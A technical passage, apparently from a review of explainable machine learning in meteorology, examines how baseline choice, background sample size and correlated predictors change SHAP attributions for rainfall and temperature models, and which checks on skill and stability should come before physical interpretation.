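The SHAP values of a forecast add up to the difference between that forecast and the model's output for the baseline. They explain why the model predicted this much rain rather than the baseline amount, so changing the baseline can completely change the SHAP values even when the model and the weather stay the same.

The toy model from the previous section, *rain = 2 + 4h + 3w + 5hw*, predicts 14 mm for a storm with moist air and ascent. If the baseline is a dry day without ascent (2 mm), SHAP attributes 6.5 mm to humidity and 5.5 mm to ascent. If it is a moist day without ascent (6 mm), SHAP attributes all 8 mm of the difference to ascent and none to humidity. If it is a dry day with ascent (5 mm), SHAP attributes all 9 mm to humidity. One researcher could therefore report that ascent drives rain and another that moisture does, both using correct SHAP values for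 the same storm. Humidity gets zero in the second case only because the storm was no moister than the baseline day.

Most SHAP studies use a background set instead of one baseline day. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) defines the attribution for such a set as the expected attribution when the baseline is drawn at random from it. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, prove that this expected value equals the marginal SHAP value.

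The make-up of the background set therefore matters as much as the choice of a single day. Suppose two stations share the toy model, and ascent occurs on 20% of days at both, independently of humidity. At the first station, 90% of days are moist, and SHAP assigns 0.7 mm of the 14 mm storm to humidity and 6.2 mm to ascent. At the second, only 20% of days are moist, and SHAP assigns 5.6 mm of the same storm to humidity and 4.8 mm to ascent. A map of these values would show ascent as the larger contributor in wet regions and humidity as the larger contributor in dry ones. The map would fairly describe how a storm differs from an ordinary day in each place, but it would not be evidence that the model learned different physics for the two.

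*VARSHAP* (2025) treats SHAP's dependence on the baseline as an inherent flaw. In its test, changing only distant parts of a dataset turned one input's SHAP value from positive to negative, although the model behaved as before near the point being explained. Merrick and Taly instead want the user to choose the reference deliberately, as part of the question. Their view seems more useful for rain, provided the user does make that choice. If a background set mixes tropical and Scottish stations, the attributions for a Scottish storm will partly reflect the differences between the two climates.

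### Four baselines for one temperature prediction

Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, tested baselines on a climate problem, using 80 simulations from one climate model that covered 1850 to 2100 under a high-emissions scenario. The network received a map of one year's mean surface air temperature (10,512 grid points) from a single simulation and predicted that year's global mean temperature averaged over all the simulations. Averaging removes most of the natural variability, such as El Niño, so the network had to separate the warming signal from the variability in its input map. The network was small, with two hidden layers of eight and five units. It was trained on 70 simulations, and its mean absolute error on the other ten was about 0.07°C.

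Mamalakis and colleagues then explained one prediction, 15.4°C for the year 2022 in one simulation, against four baselines.

| Baseline | Network output for it | Attributions sum to | Where the attributions were largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero at every grid point | about 0°C | +15.4°C | 55°S to 55°N, and parts of Antarctica |
| Mean of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | +1.3°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, North Pacific |
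| The year 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3°C | North Pacific and Southern Ocean |
| Mean of 2070–2100 | 18°C | −2.6°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, North Pacific |

The Himalayas mattered greatly for the difference between 2022 and the nineteenth century, but not for the difference between 2022 and a planet at 0°C. Much of the deep tropics stood out only against the 0°C baseline. Integrated gradients and DeepSHAP gave almost identical maps with the same baseline, so the choice of baseline mattered far more here than the choice of method. Mamalakis and colleagues added in the version published in 2023 that a network with 12 hidden layers gave very similar results.

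Their reading of the zero-baseline map shows how easily a physical story attaches itself to a baseline. They take the tropical attributions as a sign that the network has learned the basic idea that sunlight and the greenhouse effect keep the planet above 0°C. There is a plainer explanation. In a linear model, as the previous section noted, an attribution is the input's weight times the departure of its value from the baseline value:

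*wᵢ (xᵢ − bᵢ)*

Tropical grid points are 25°C or more above a baseline of 0°C, so they get large attributions even if their weights are ordinary. The map would change again if temperatures were in kelvin, because a zero baseline would then be absolute zero. The result for 2025 is more informative. A strong El Niño-type pattern that year put the tropical Pacific far from the baseline, yet the attributions there were small. The network must therefore give that pattern little weight, as it should.

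In a linear model, changing *bᵢ* shifts all of a predictor's SHAP values by the same amount, but the slope of SHAP value against predictor value stays at *wᵢ*. In a nearly linear model, then, a test of whether more humidity raises the forecast gives the same result for any baseline, while a ranking of predictors may not. When predictors interact, the slope can depend on the baseline. On a day with ascent, the toy model's slope for humidity is 6.5 mm if the baseline has no ascent and 9 mm if it does. Both slopes are positive, but the sign could also change with the baseline for a predictor such as temperature, whose effect can reverse with the other inputs.

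### Baselines for rain

| Baseline | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Annual mean of every input | Why does this forecast differ from that for average conditions? | Credits the season along with the storm |
| Mean for the time of year | What was unusual for the season? | The mean state may never occur |
| Dry days in the same season | Why did the model predict rain and not a dry day? | Dry days come in several kinds |
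| Moist days that stayed dry | Why did this moist day bring rain? | Humidity gets little credit by design |
| Random sample of training days | Why is this forecast above or below the model's average? | Mixes seasons, and places if the data are pooled |
| Days similar to this one | Which small, realistic changes matter? | Close to a sensitivity, and blind to what the days share |

Many studies take the first option, sometimes without saying that they made a choice. Software often sets the baseline to zero, which is the mean of any standardised input. *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026) describes such a baseline as a "neutral atmospheric state". In raw units, however, zero humidity means completely dry air. *DPSformer* used a zero baseline, and its ranking of predictors matched meteorological theory. That match concerns the effects of departures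 from whatever state zero represented.

For a sequence model, the baseline is a full input sequence. *NeuralHydrology* (2019), a study of LSTMs in hydrology, used a sequence of zeros as the baseline to explain predictions made from 365 days of five weather variables. With standardised inputs, zero is each variable's mean, so this baseline represents a year of identical average days, without seasons or wet spells. An attribution to last winter's temperature would then partly reflect that winters are colder than the annual mean.

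The same difficulty may affect a case in *GNN-VIEW* (Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues, 2026), which uses integrated gradients to explain a poor rain forecast for Hurricane Laura just after its landfall in August 2020. The baseline was the climatological mean of each field. Temperature and geopotential high in the atmosphere led a fairly flat ranking, and moisture and wind hardly featured. Lucatelli and colleagues suggest that their coarse network falls back on large-scale circulation. But if the mean covers the whole year, the upper air over Louisiana in late August is warmer than the baseline even in calm weather, so some of the attribution may reflect the season rather than the storm. The season would not explain the low rank of moisture, since August air there is also much moister than average. Repeating the calculation with ordinary August days as the baseline would help separate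 the two explanations.

A dry baseline suits the question most readers have in mind, but it has to represent real conditions, such as a sample of observed dry days. Setting every input to its minimum would remove the moisture but distort the other inputs. *RainPro-8* (2025), for example, describes a network that forecasts rain over Europe up to eight hours ahead from inputs that include wind components and surface pressure. The minimum of a westerly wind component is an easterly gale, and the minimum of pressure is a deep storm, so this baseline would combine the driest air with some of the stormiest conditions in the data. A network might well predict no rain for it, but it wouldn't resemble any real dry day.

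Merrick and Taly explained a credit model's default score of 0.28 for a rejected loan application using two backgrounds. Against all applications, credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each got an attribution of 0.00. Against accepted applications only, they got 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03, respectively. Comparing a wet day only with dry days could similarly bring out secondary ingredients of rain, because the background would no longer contain wet days that dilute the contrast.

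The last row of the table comes from *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, which used nearby real states as the background in a test on a small chaotic system. The pattern of SHAP values resembled that of the gradients. A forecaster who wants to know what could still change tomorrow's forecast might prefer this baseline to the others.

### Why average rain is a poor normal day

The mean is a tolerable baseline for temperature, which is often near its average, but not for rainfall. Suppose that out of 100 days, 70 are dry, 20 bring 5 mm of rain, eight bring 20 mm and two bring 70 mm. The mean is 4 mm, an amount that fell on none of those days, and the median is zero. If the model's input is the logarithm of 1 plus the rainfall in millimetres, the mean input corresponds to about 1 mm. An "average" baseline for yesterday's rain could therefore be 4, 1 or 0 mm, depending on the preprocessing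 and on whether the analyst uses the mean or the median. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) points out that tabular data rarely contain a neutral reference, and that choosing zero, the mean or the median can fundamentally shift the attributions.

With the 4 mm baseline, the previous day's rain is below the baseline on the 70 days out of 100 that follow a dry day. If the network predicts more rain after wet days, the previous day's rain gets a negative attribution on each of these 70 days, and these attributions raise its importance ranking.

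Setting the other inputs to their averages can also produce unrealistic weather. Averaging westerly and easterly days gives calm conditions that may be rare, and averaging weather maps removes the fronts. Because the ingredients of rain combine multiplicatively, the forecast for average inputs also differs from the average forecast. Suppose that in the toy model half the days have both moist air and ascent and the other half have neither. The average forecast is 8 mm, but the forecast for *h = w = 0.5* is 6.75 mm. For a storm of 14 mm, SHAP therefore divides 6 mm among the inputs against the background set and 7.25 mm against the mean state. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that even the average forecast may match no real day.

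Drawing reference values evenly from the whole possible range is worse. Merrick and Taly tried this on a model that predicts personal income, using data in which more than 90% of people have no capital gains. Nearly every reference person then had a capital gain, and the attribution for capital gains was −0.79, compared with −0.03 when references were drawn from the real data. Rain in the preceding hours is also usually zero, so its attribution could be distorted in the same way.

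### How many background days

A background set is a sample, so attributions computed from it have sampling error. Merrick and Taly give the 95% confidence interval for a SHAP value as the mean over the references plus or minus 1.96 *s*/√*N*, where *s* is the standard deviation of the single-reference attributions and *N* is the number of references. If humidity's attribution has a standard deviation of 5 mm across reference days, the interval is about ±1 mm with 100 days and ±0.3 mm with 1,000.

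In one of their examples, a model of hourly bicycle rentals, the hour of the day had an attribution of −10 rentals when 100 references were used, with an interval from −36 to 15. With the full test set, the interval was from 0 to 5.1. Yet the hour had the largest attribution in over 60% of the individual comparisons, because these attributions had opposite signs and cancelled only in the mean. Wind direction could easily behave like this in a rain model, so it is worth plotting the spread over the references as well as the mean.

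Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, drew 100 background sets of each size for a network that predicts deaths in intensive care. Increasing the set size from 100 to 1,000 samples cut the variance of the SHAP values for age by a factor of about 14. A score for how closely the variable rankings matched in exact order, where 1 means identical, rose only from 0.43 to 0.64. The most and least important variables kept their places better than those in the middle. In a rain study, it is therefore safer to claim that humidity ranks near the top than that it ranks fourth and wind fifth.

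In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) reran SHAP with fresh background sets of 100 samples, the size common in SHAP tutorials, on four datasets about people's finances and health. Even the leading features often changed, including for predictions that the model made with high confidence. Some of this variation may come from KernelSHAP's random choice of subsets, which they could not fully control. Summarising the background by clustering made the results more repeatable, but they could then differ sharply from those obtained with the full training set as the background. Fixing the random seed also makes results repeatable without making them accurate.

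Neither study used weather data, and rainfall poses additional problems. If the heaviest 2% of days matter, a random baseline of 100 days has a 13% chance of including none of them. A hundred consecutive days also provide less information than a hundred scattered ones because neighbouring days resemble each other.

### What a study should report

According to Mamalakis and colleagues, geoscience papers that use attribution methods usually do not discuss the baseline. Readers need to know which days, places and seasons the baseline covers, how many samples it has, how the researchers selected them, and what any zero in it means in physical units. They also need the model's output for the baseline, because the attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and that output. When a study compares several attribution methods, they need a common baseline, because changing the baseline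 changes the question being answered, and the resulting differences will look like differences between methods.

A study can describe its baseline, and how the results depend on it, in a few lines: "We explain winter forecasts at one station against 1,000 dry winter days, drawn at random from the training years. The model's average forecast for these days is 0.2 mm. Humidity and westerly wind remained the top two features across ten redraws. When we instead used moist winter days without precipitation as the baseline, humidity fell to sixth." The last sentence is the one most likely to be missing, but readers need it to judge whether "humidity matters most" describes the model or only the comparison.

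## Humidity, temperature and other correlated inputs

Marginal SHAP fills in missing inputs from the background set, so the network has to predict rain from a mix of values from the forecast day and a background day. This is harmless if the inputs vary independently, but weather predictors rarely do.

Some inputs can be calculated exactly from others. Relative humidity follows from specific humidity, temperature and pressure, so if a network receives all four, one is redundant. The mean temperature between two pressure levels sets the distance between them, so temperature and geopotential carry much of the same information. Other predictors vary together because the same weather system affects them. A moist air mass usually raises the humidity at both 850 and 700 hPa, a warm spell raises temperatures for days, and a passing front changes temperature, wind and humidity within an hour or two.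 Neighbouring grid cells also resemble each other, as do some distant regions that respond to the same large-scale pattern.

### Weather that cannot happen

Suppose the forecast is for a winter day at 0°C, and one background day is a summer day at 25°C with a relative humidity of 80%. For one subset of predictors, SHAP combines the winter temperature with the summer humidity. The summer air has a vapour pressure of 25.4 hPa, but air at 0°C is saturated at 6.1 hPa, so the mixture has a relative humidity of over 400%. If relative humidity is also a predictor, its value in the same mixture may still be 80%. Background days from the same season make the mixtures less extreme, but saturated winter air at 10°C still has twice the vapour pressure of saturated air at 0°C.

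In a sequence model, the mixtures also change abruptly from day to day. If each day of a 30-day history is a separate player, mixing a January sequence with a July one can make the temperature jump by 25°C one day and back the next.

Training does not constrain a network's predictions for such inputs. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) gives the example of an image classifier that happens to label pictures with many random black pixels as dogs. Attributions for a real photograph of a dog could then depend heavily on this quirk, because the calculation blacks out pixels at random.

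Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, measured how often this leads to wrong explanations. They generated 10,000 artificial data points with 20 inputs each. In 99% of the points, all the inputs were noisy readings of one hidden value. In the other 1%, the first five inputs took the opposite value. A tree-based outlier detector found all of these outliers, and the correct explanation was always that the first five inputs disagreed with the rest. Marginal SHAP failed to give those five the largest values in a quarter of cases when the noise was minimal, and in two thirds when it was strongest. Conditional SHAP made far fewer errors. Marginal SHAP failed because its mixtures were themselves outliers, so the detector flagged them even for subsets that left out all five deviating inputs. Marginal SHAP could mislead a researcher in the same way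 about a network that has learned to associate unusual combinations of inputs with extreme rain.

### Three models with the same forecasts

Unrealistic inputs also allow equally good models to receive different attributions. Let *a* be the specific humidity at 850 hPa now and *b* its value an hour ago, both standardised so that their average is zero. Suppose that the two are always equal in the training record. Three models of rain, in mm above the average, then make identical forecasts on every day in the record:

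| Model | Forecast at *a* = *b* = 1 | Marginal SHAP (*a*, *b*) | Conditional SHAP (*a*, *b*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10*a* | 10 | (10, 0) | (5, 5) |
| 5*a* + 5*b* | 10 | (5, 5) | (5, 5) |
| 20*a* − 10*b* | 10 | (20, −10) | (5, 5) |

Each input's marginal SHAP value is its weight times its departure from the baseline of zero. The calculation runs each model at *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, a combination that never occurs, and gets 10, 5 and 20 mm. Conditional SHAP instead fills in the missing *b* with 1, the value that accompanies *a* = 1, so either input alone already gives the full 10 mm. The input added first is assigned all 10 mm and the other none, so averaging over the two orders gives each input 5 mm.

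With marginal SHAP, a researcher who trained the first model would report that only current humidity matters, while one who trained the third would report that earlier humidity suppresses rain. No observation supports the second term in the third model's formula when 20*a* − 10*b* is rewritten as 10*a* + 10(*a* − *b*), because humidity never rose within an hour in this record. The term could still be mistaken for a physical effect in which rain falls when humidity rises. Integrated gradients also gives (20, −10) for this model. The straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) passes only through realistic states, but the gradient for *b* still describes a change in *b* alone.

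Humidity and temperature can produce the same ambiguity without any two inputs being equal. If *e* is the vapour pressure and *e*ₛ its saturation value, which depends only on temperature, relative humidity as a fraction is RH = *e*/*e*ₛ. On every real day, these three expressions are therefore the same number:

*ln e*

*ln RH + ln e*ₛ

*2 ln e − ln RH − ln e*ₛ

A rain model could use any of them. If the temperature rises while the other inputs stay fixed, the first expression stays the same, the second rises and the third falls. The temperature attribution of a model that receives both humidity variables therefore has no expected sign, and may be positive, negative or zero while the model's forecasts stay the same.

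Exact redundancy is the extreme case, so suppose instead that *a* and *b* have a correlation of 0.9, that the true relation is 5*a* + 5*b*, and that random scatter adds an error of 8 mm. The root-mean-square error is 8.0 mm for the true model, 8.3 mm for 10*a* and 10.4 mm for 20*a* − 10*b*. A test set would reveal the third model's larger error but might not distinguish the first two models. At a correlation of 0.99, the third model's error is also only 8.3 mm. Rankings can therefore be wrong at correlations where a reversed sign would still noticeably increase the error.

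### How training chooses among them

Training details that have little to do with weather determine which of these models a researcher gets. A penalty on the squared weights favours 5*a* + 5*b*, because an even split has the smallest sum of squares. Without a penalty, gradient descent on a linear model changes the weights of two identical inputs by the same amount, so any random difference between their starting weights remains after training.

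Boosted trees have their own bias, which concentrates importance on one of several correlated inputs. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, trace it to each new tree fitting the errors left by the earlier ones. If the first tree splits on one of two correlated inputs, it removes part of the signal they share. The remaining errors slightly favour the input already used, and this advantage grows over thousands of trees. In their test with five equally important inputs correlated at 0.9, the leading input's share of the total importance rose steadily as they added trees.

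A bigger model does not make SHAP rankings more repeatable, but averaging the SHAP values of independently trained models can. Caraker and colleagues scored how closely the rankings from repeated runs matched, with 1 meaning identical. In an artificial test, a single tuned model scored 0.958, a very large one with about 15,000 trees scored 0.938, and averaging scored about 0.977. These gaps are small, but on breast cancer measurements, where radius, perimeter and area describe much the same thing, averaging raised the score from 0.376 to 0.925. Humidity values at neighbouring pressure levels overlap in a similar way.

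### Networks trained on the same data

The most thorough test for neural networks in geoscience is *The influence of correlated features on neural network attribution methods in geoscience* (Krell, Mamalakis and colleagues, 2025). It examines whether correlated inputs make the attribution method describe a network badly or make the networks themselves differ.

They built artificial maps of sea surface temperature on an 18 by 32 grid with 460 ocean cells, taking the correlations between cells from observations. The target was a sum of 460 separate curves, one for each ocean cell, so the true contribution of every cell was known. They then strengthened the correlations in steps by blending the observed correlation matrix with one in which all cells are perfectly correlated, which gave nine levels of correlation. For each level they drew training sets of 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000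 maps. On each set they trained ten networks that differed only in their random starting weights, for a total of 360 networks.

Krell and colleagues explained 100 validation maps with each network, using KernelSHAP and input-times-gradient. KernelSHAP needed 10,000 model evaluations per map because its results still changed from run to run with 1,000 or 5,000. The average match between the attributions and the truth did not fall as correlation increased, and with 1,000 training maps it rose at first. But the spread grew considerably, with a sharp jump at the sixth of the nine correlation levels. Some networks produced attributions close to the truth, while others trained on the same data produced attributions far from it. With a million training maps, SHAP attributions matched the truth almost perfectly at every correlation level.

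Few rain studies have that much data. Forty years of daily records from one station contain about 14,600 days, and successive days are not independent. Such a dataset is closer to the smaller experiments, where the spread was large.

Krell and colleagues concluded that the networks had learned different functions. Tests that changed some inputs and checked whether the output moved as the attributions implied gave similar scores at all levels of correlation. Applying SHAP to blocks of 2 by 2 cells or more also gave almost the same result as summing the SHAP values of the single cells, which they took as a sign that SHAP was handling the correlated cells correctly.

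That second argument is weaker than it looks. In a model that adds up the effects of its inputs, the marginal SHAP value of a block always equals the sum over its cells, however strong the correlation. The target was such a sum, so a network that learned it well was almost certain to pass the test. Moisture and ascent multiply in producing rain, so a block's value can differ from the sum over its cells. Krell and colleagues found large differences in their earlier work on FogNet, a convolutional network for coastal fog, where the choice of grouping could give completely opposite descriptions of the model.

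The blocks made the networks more consistent. Agreement with the truth rose substantially between single cells and 2 by 2 blocks, which suggests that the networks often differed only in which of several neighbouring cells they used. Krell and colleagues found that the more the networks agreed with each other, the closer their attributions were to the truth, in a roughly linear relationship. Low agreement between networks could therefore be a warning sign where the truth is unknown. They recommend training several networks, comparing their attributions and trying larger blocks. However, they tested only fully connected networks and an additive target, and they ask for further tests before others rely on the relationship.

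### True to the model or true to the data

If marginal SHAP depends so much on accidents of training, conditional SHAP looks like the obvious replacement. For a model *f*, the two methods differ only in how they calculate *v(S)*:

*marginal: v(S) = E[ f(x*ₛ*, X′) ]*

*conditional: v(S) = E[ f(X) | X*ₛ *= x*ₛ* ]*

*X′* stands for the missing inputs of a background sample. The second average includes only states that share the known values *x*ₛ. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that the two averages agree only when the inputs are independent. They think the choice of *v(S)* often matters more than any other choice in the method.

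Frye and colleagues argue for the conditional version. Adding a relation that always holds in the data can turn any model into another that makes the same predictions on real inputs, just as the three humidity expressions above are interchangeable. Conditional SHAP gives both models the same attributions, but marginal SHAP does not. Frye and colleagues retrained a network that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, adding a penalty on any dependence on the person's sex. The new network made the same prediction for 98.5% of the data. The marginal SHAP value for sex fell to zero, while the conditional values hardly changed. A network can thus stop using an input directly and recover its information from other inputs.

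The argument against conditional SHAP is that it gives credit to inputs the model never uses. The model 10*a* does not use *b*, but conditional SHAP still gives *b* 5 mm. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, demonstrated this with health records of 25,535 people. They trained a linear model of the risk of death on age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement, but not body mass index. Conditional SHAP still assigned importance to body mass index because it is correlated with the model's inputs.

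They concluded that the choice between marginal and conditional SHAP depends on the purpose, and tested one case for each. For a model of loan defaults, they reset each applicant's inputs to the average one by one, in order of SHAP value. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal SHAP ranking than with the conditional one, as expected, because changing an input the model does not use has no effect. In the second test, they took real measurements of 1,000 genes and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a lasso, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest, and conditional SHAP found more of the 40 genes than marginal SHAP did. When they replaced the lasso with a model that spreads its weights over correlated inputs, marginal SHAP also did better.

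Asking whether a rain network has learned physics is closer to the loan case, because the question is about the network. Suppose a network uses only temperature, in a climate where temperature and specific humidity follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.8. On a day when both are one standard deviation above average, conditional SHAP gives humidity 40% of the credit. A researcher could then report that the network had learned the role of moisture, even though it never used humidity. Frye and colleagues show that as a model approaches the best possible one, its conditional SHAP values come to describe how the inputs are associated with the outcome in the data. For a skilful rain network, agreement between these values and physics would therefore largely reflect physical relationships in the weather data.

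Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, also object to the conditional version, arguing that it depends too much on the distribution of the data and can give misleading explanations. As a compromise, they propose ManifoldShap, which keeps the marginal approach but evaluates the model only at realistic inputs, so the model's behaviour at impossible values such as 400% humidity doesn't affect the attributions. Someone still has to decide which inputs count as realistic, and a short record makes that hard for rare heavy rain.

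If marginal and conditional SHAP agree closely on the values for humidity and temperature, correlation is probably not distorting the result much. If they differ widely, the marginal values show what this particular network does when its inputs vary independently, and the conditional values show what the data would support. Studies often don't report which version they used, and it can't safely be inferred from the software's default. TreeSHAP has one mode that takes its baseline from the trees and another that computes marginal values. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases use the marginal mode by default. The tree-based mode does not compute conditional SHAP values. Frye and colleagues found that the TreeSHAP of the time roughly followed the marginal values, with extra credit for the most predictive input, because trees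 tend to split on it first.

### Removing predictors

The simplest remedy is to give the model fewer correlated inputs. Hunt and Turner (2023) did this in two steps in *Using interpretable gradient-boosted decision-tree ensembles to uncover novel dynamical relationships*, a study of monsoon low-pressure systems, which bring most of South Asia's summer rain. Their data covered 5,337 time points from 242 systems, with 43 candidate predictors. One of their five models predicted the average rain within 400 km of a system's centre over the next six hours and explained almost three quarters of its variance.

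The researchers first looked for pairs or groups of predictors that shared at least half their variance, which means a positive or negative correlation of at least about 0.71. (*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* gives the threshold as a correlation of 0.5.) They removed six predictors, including the spin of the air at 700 hPa, which closely followed the spin at 850 and 500 hPa. They kept two correlated pairs, including latitude and the share of land around the storm, because the predictors in each pair describe different physical properties.

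In the second step, they trained a separate model on each of the 37 remaining predictors alone, then ran it with each of the other 36 in its place, making 1,332 substitutions for each predicted quantity. If the output with the substitute still reproduced at least half the variance of the original output, they dropped whichever of the two predictors had the smaller average SHAP value in the full model. This removed the year, one of the two soil moisture layers, and the storm's own speed, which resembled the wind.

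Pruning makes the remaining attributions more stable but changes their meaning. Spin at 850 and 500 hPa both ranked highly in the rain model, and some of that credit may belong to spin at the level between them. A predictor missing from the list may still play a role in the atmosphere. Checking pairs can also miss a redundancy among three variables. For example, if the logarithms of vapour pressure and saturation vapour pressure vary equally and have a correlation of 0.7, the logarithm of relative humidity has a correlation of 0.39 with the first and −0.39 with the second. No pair reaches the threshold, so all three stay, although any two of them determine the third exactly. Regressing each predictor on all the others would reveal the redundancy.

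When a network takes maps as input, removing correlated grid cells is rarely an option. Krell and colleagues point out that a single cell means little by itself and that removing cells would destroy the spatial patterns the network is supposed to learn.

### Grouping and estimating

Grouping keeps all the inputs but treats the correlated ones as a single player, as some studies already do to reduce computation. In the example with *a* and *b*, the group's attribution is 10 mm for all three models. The calculation also keeps the two values together, so it never queries the models at *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.

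Grouping correlated inputs makes some questions unanswerable. Relative humidity is tied to both specific humidity and temperature. If the two humidity variables are grouped and temperature is left separate, the three equivalent expressions still give temperature a zero, a positive and a negative attribution. Only grouping all three removes the ambiguity, but then the attribution can't be used to tell whether warmth or moisture raised the forecast. Grouping also requires a correlation cutoff, and distant regions that vary together do not form a natural block on a map. It is therefore best to choose the groups on physical grounds before computing anything, and to report the result for at least one other grouping.

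Conditional SHAP avoids these choices but needs the distribution of the missing inputs given the known ones. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that this distribution is usually unknown and that estimating it more accurately takes more computation. Estimating it from similar days in the record is difficult because few days match on several inputs at once. With five roughly independent inputs, each near its average and matched to within a quarter of a standard deviation, about four of 14,600 days would qualify, and for a heavy storm there may be none.

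Most methods therefore rely on a model of the data. Chen and colleagues assume that the inputs follow a joint normal distribution. This suits temperature better than rainfall or relative humidity, which has an upper limit. Frye and colleagues offer two more flexible approaches, training either a generative network to fill in missing inputs or a network to predict *v(S)* directly from partial inputs. SHAPformer, the transformer by Hertel and colleagues, takes a similar approach. Each of these methods adds a source of error, because a poor model of the inputs yields poor attributions even when the precipitation model is perfect. The shapr software package offers many such estimators, but *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* points out that it does not provide reliable confidence intervals for its importance estimates. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*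 adds that Earth science data rarely constrain the necessary assumptions well.

### Comparing many trained models

A researcher can measure the ambiguity, rather than try to remove it, by training the same model several times. In *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads give a computer-checked proof that a ranking of correlated inputs cannot match the model, stay the same after retraining, and place every input in order. If one good model ranks *a* above *b* and another ranks *b* above *a*, a single fixed ranking contradicts one of them. A ranking that follows the model changes with each retraining, and the only other option is to report a tie.

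Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable attributions in 68% of them, which they consider a lower bound because their test would miss many cases. When two inputs are interchangeable, retraining can reverse their SHAP ranking half the time. Conditional SHAP does not solve this when the two inputs have equal effects.

Their recommended test compares two inputs across *M* trained models:

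*Z = mean difference in importance / (standard deviation of the difference / √M)*

If the absolute value of *Z* is below 1.96, the order of the two inputs is not reliable. The test needs at least five models. Suppose that across ten rain networks, specific humidity at 850 hPa is on average 0.3 mm more important than at 700 hPa, with a standard deviation of 0.9 mm. Then *Z* is about 1.05, so the two inputs are treated as tied. In experiments on boosted trees, averaging the SHAP values over 25 or more models reduced the rate of reversals to below 1%. If all the models use the same background set, the averaged values are also the exact SHAP values of the models' average forecast, so a researcher can use that forecast and explain it directly.

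Retraining takes little compute for trees or a small LSTM at one station, but a great deal for a global weather network. Retraining with only a new random seed also cannot reveal a bias that all the models share. Ten networks trained with the same penalty on squared weights would all learn roughly 5*a* + 5*b* and give almost identical attributions, even if only *a* affected the rain. Changing the penalty or the architecture between runs, as well as the random seed, gives a better idea of how much of the ranking comes from the data.

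## Checking that the attributions describe a skilful, stable model

The table lists the checks to run before comparing attributions with physics. Skill comes first because there is little reason to run the other checks if the model fails this one. For example, ten retrained networks can produce the same ranking of predictors and still forecast rain no better than guessing.

| Check | What the researcher does | Failure it catches |
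|---|---|---|
| Skill | Compares the forecasts with climatology and persistence on unseen years | The attributions explain a model that has learned little of use |
| Stability | Retrains with several random seeds and recomputes the ranking | The ranking belongs to one training run |
| Deletion | Replaces the top-ranked inputs with baseline values and reruns the model | The attributions miss inputs that the model relies on |
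| Untrained copy | Computes attributions for the same architecture with random weights | The pattern comes from the architecture or the input data |
| Known answer | Repeats the procedure on artificial data made with a known formula | The attribution method gives wrong values |

### Skill against climatology and persistence

Forecasters usually measure skill as

*skill = 1 − MSE(model) / MSE(reference)*

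where MSE is the mean squared error. Zero means no better than the reference, and 1 means a perfect forecast. Climatology is the average for the place and time of year, taken from the training years. Persistence repeats the latest observed value.

Whether climatology or persistence is the harder reference to beat depends on the correlation ρ between the forecast quantity's values at the start and end of the forecast. If the quantity has variance σ², climatology has a mean squared error of σ² and persistence has one of 2σ²(1 − ρ), so persistence is the better forecast only if ρ exceeds 0.5. For daily rainfall amounts, ρ is usually lower than that, so climatology is harder to beat. For an hourly forecast or a three-month rainfall total, persistence may well be harder to beat.

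Wahab, Jamil and Said (2026), in *Integrating Indigenous Knowledge with Meteorological Data for Explainable Climate Prediction*, did not compare their network with either. They trained a bidirectional LSTM, which reads each sequence forwards and backwards, to predict whether it would rain in Indonesia's North Maluku islands, using data covering 12 locations and 450 days. Each input sequence held 14 days of rainfall, temperature, humidity and wind direction, along with five natural signs that local communities use to predict the weather, such as curling leaves, cloud over mountain peaks and glowing plankton.

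On the test data, the network correctly forecast 99.79% of the rainy cases. Its accuracy was 51.32%, and 51.37% of its rain forecasts were correct. These scores imply that about 51.4% of the test cases were rainy and that the network forecast rain about 99.9% of the time. It correctly forecast almost none of the dry cases. Forecasting rain every time would have given slightly better recall (100%) and accuracy (51.4%).

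Wahab and colleagues blame the low accuracy partly on severe class imbalance, but the test cases were split almost evenly. They also say the high recall makes the model suitable for early warning, although a warning issued every day would have the same recall. The training curves also show little skill, with the loss settling at about 0.68, compared with 0.69 for a constant forecast of a 51.4% chance of rain.

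The SHAP results nevertheless looked sensible. Rainfall, humidity and temperature ranked highest. Cloud over mountains and curling leaves raised the predicted chance of rain, and glowing plankton, which local people associate with fine weather, lowered it. Wahab and colleagues describe this pattern as consistent with the humid tropical climate and with traditional knowledge. However, they call the evidence "indicative rather than conclusive" and the study a proof of concept.

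SHAP can produce such a picture from a network without skill because it explains the predicted probability, which may vary by a few percentage points without falling below the threshold for a rain forecast. A summary plot scales its axis to the values, so contributions of one percentage point fill it as fully as contributions of fifty. The signs of the SHAP values may reflect weak correlations that the network learned, since training accuracy reached about 58%. They may also come from some artificial scenarios that the researchers added to the data, which were designed to preserve the relationships seen in the field.

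Traditional knowledge could also have supported either a positive or a negative attribution for cloud over the mountains. Wahab and colleagues treat this cloud as an early sign of the rainy season, which matches its positive SHAP values. Yet their table of field observations includes a traditional song from Ternate in which clouds sleeping on the peak of Gamalama are a sign of a long dry season.

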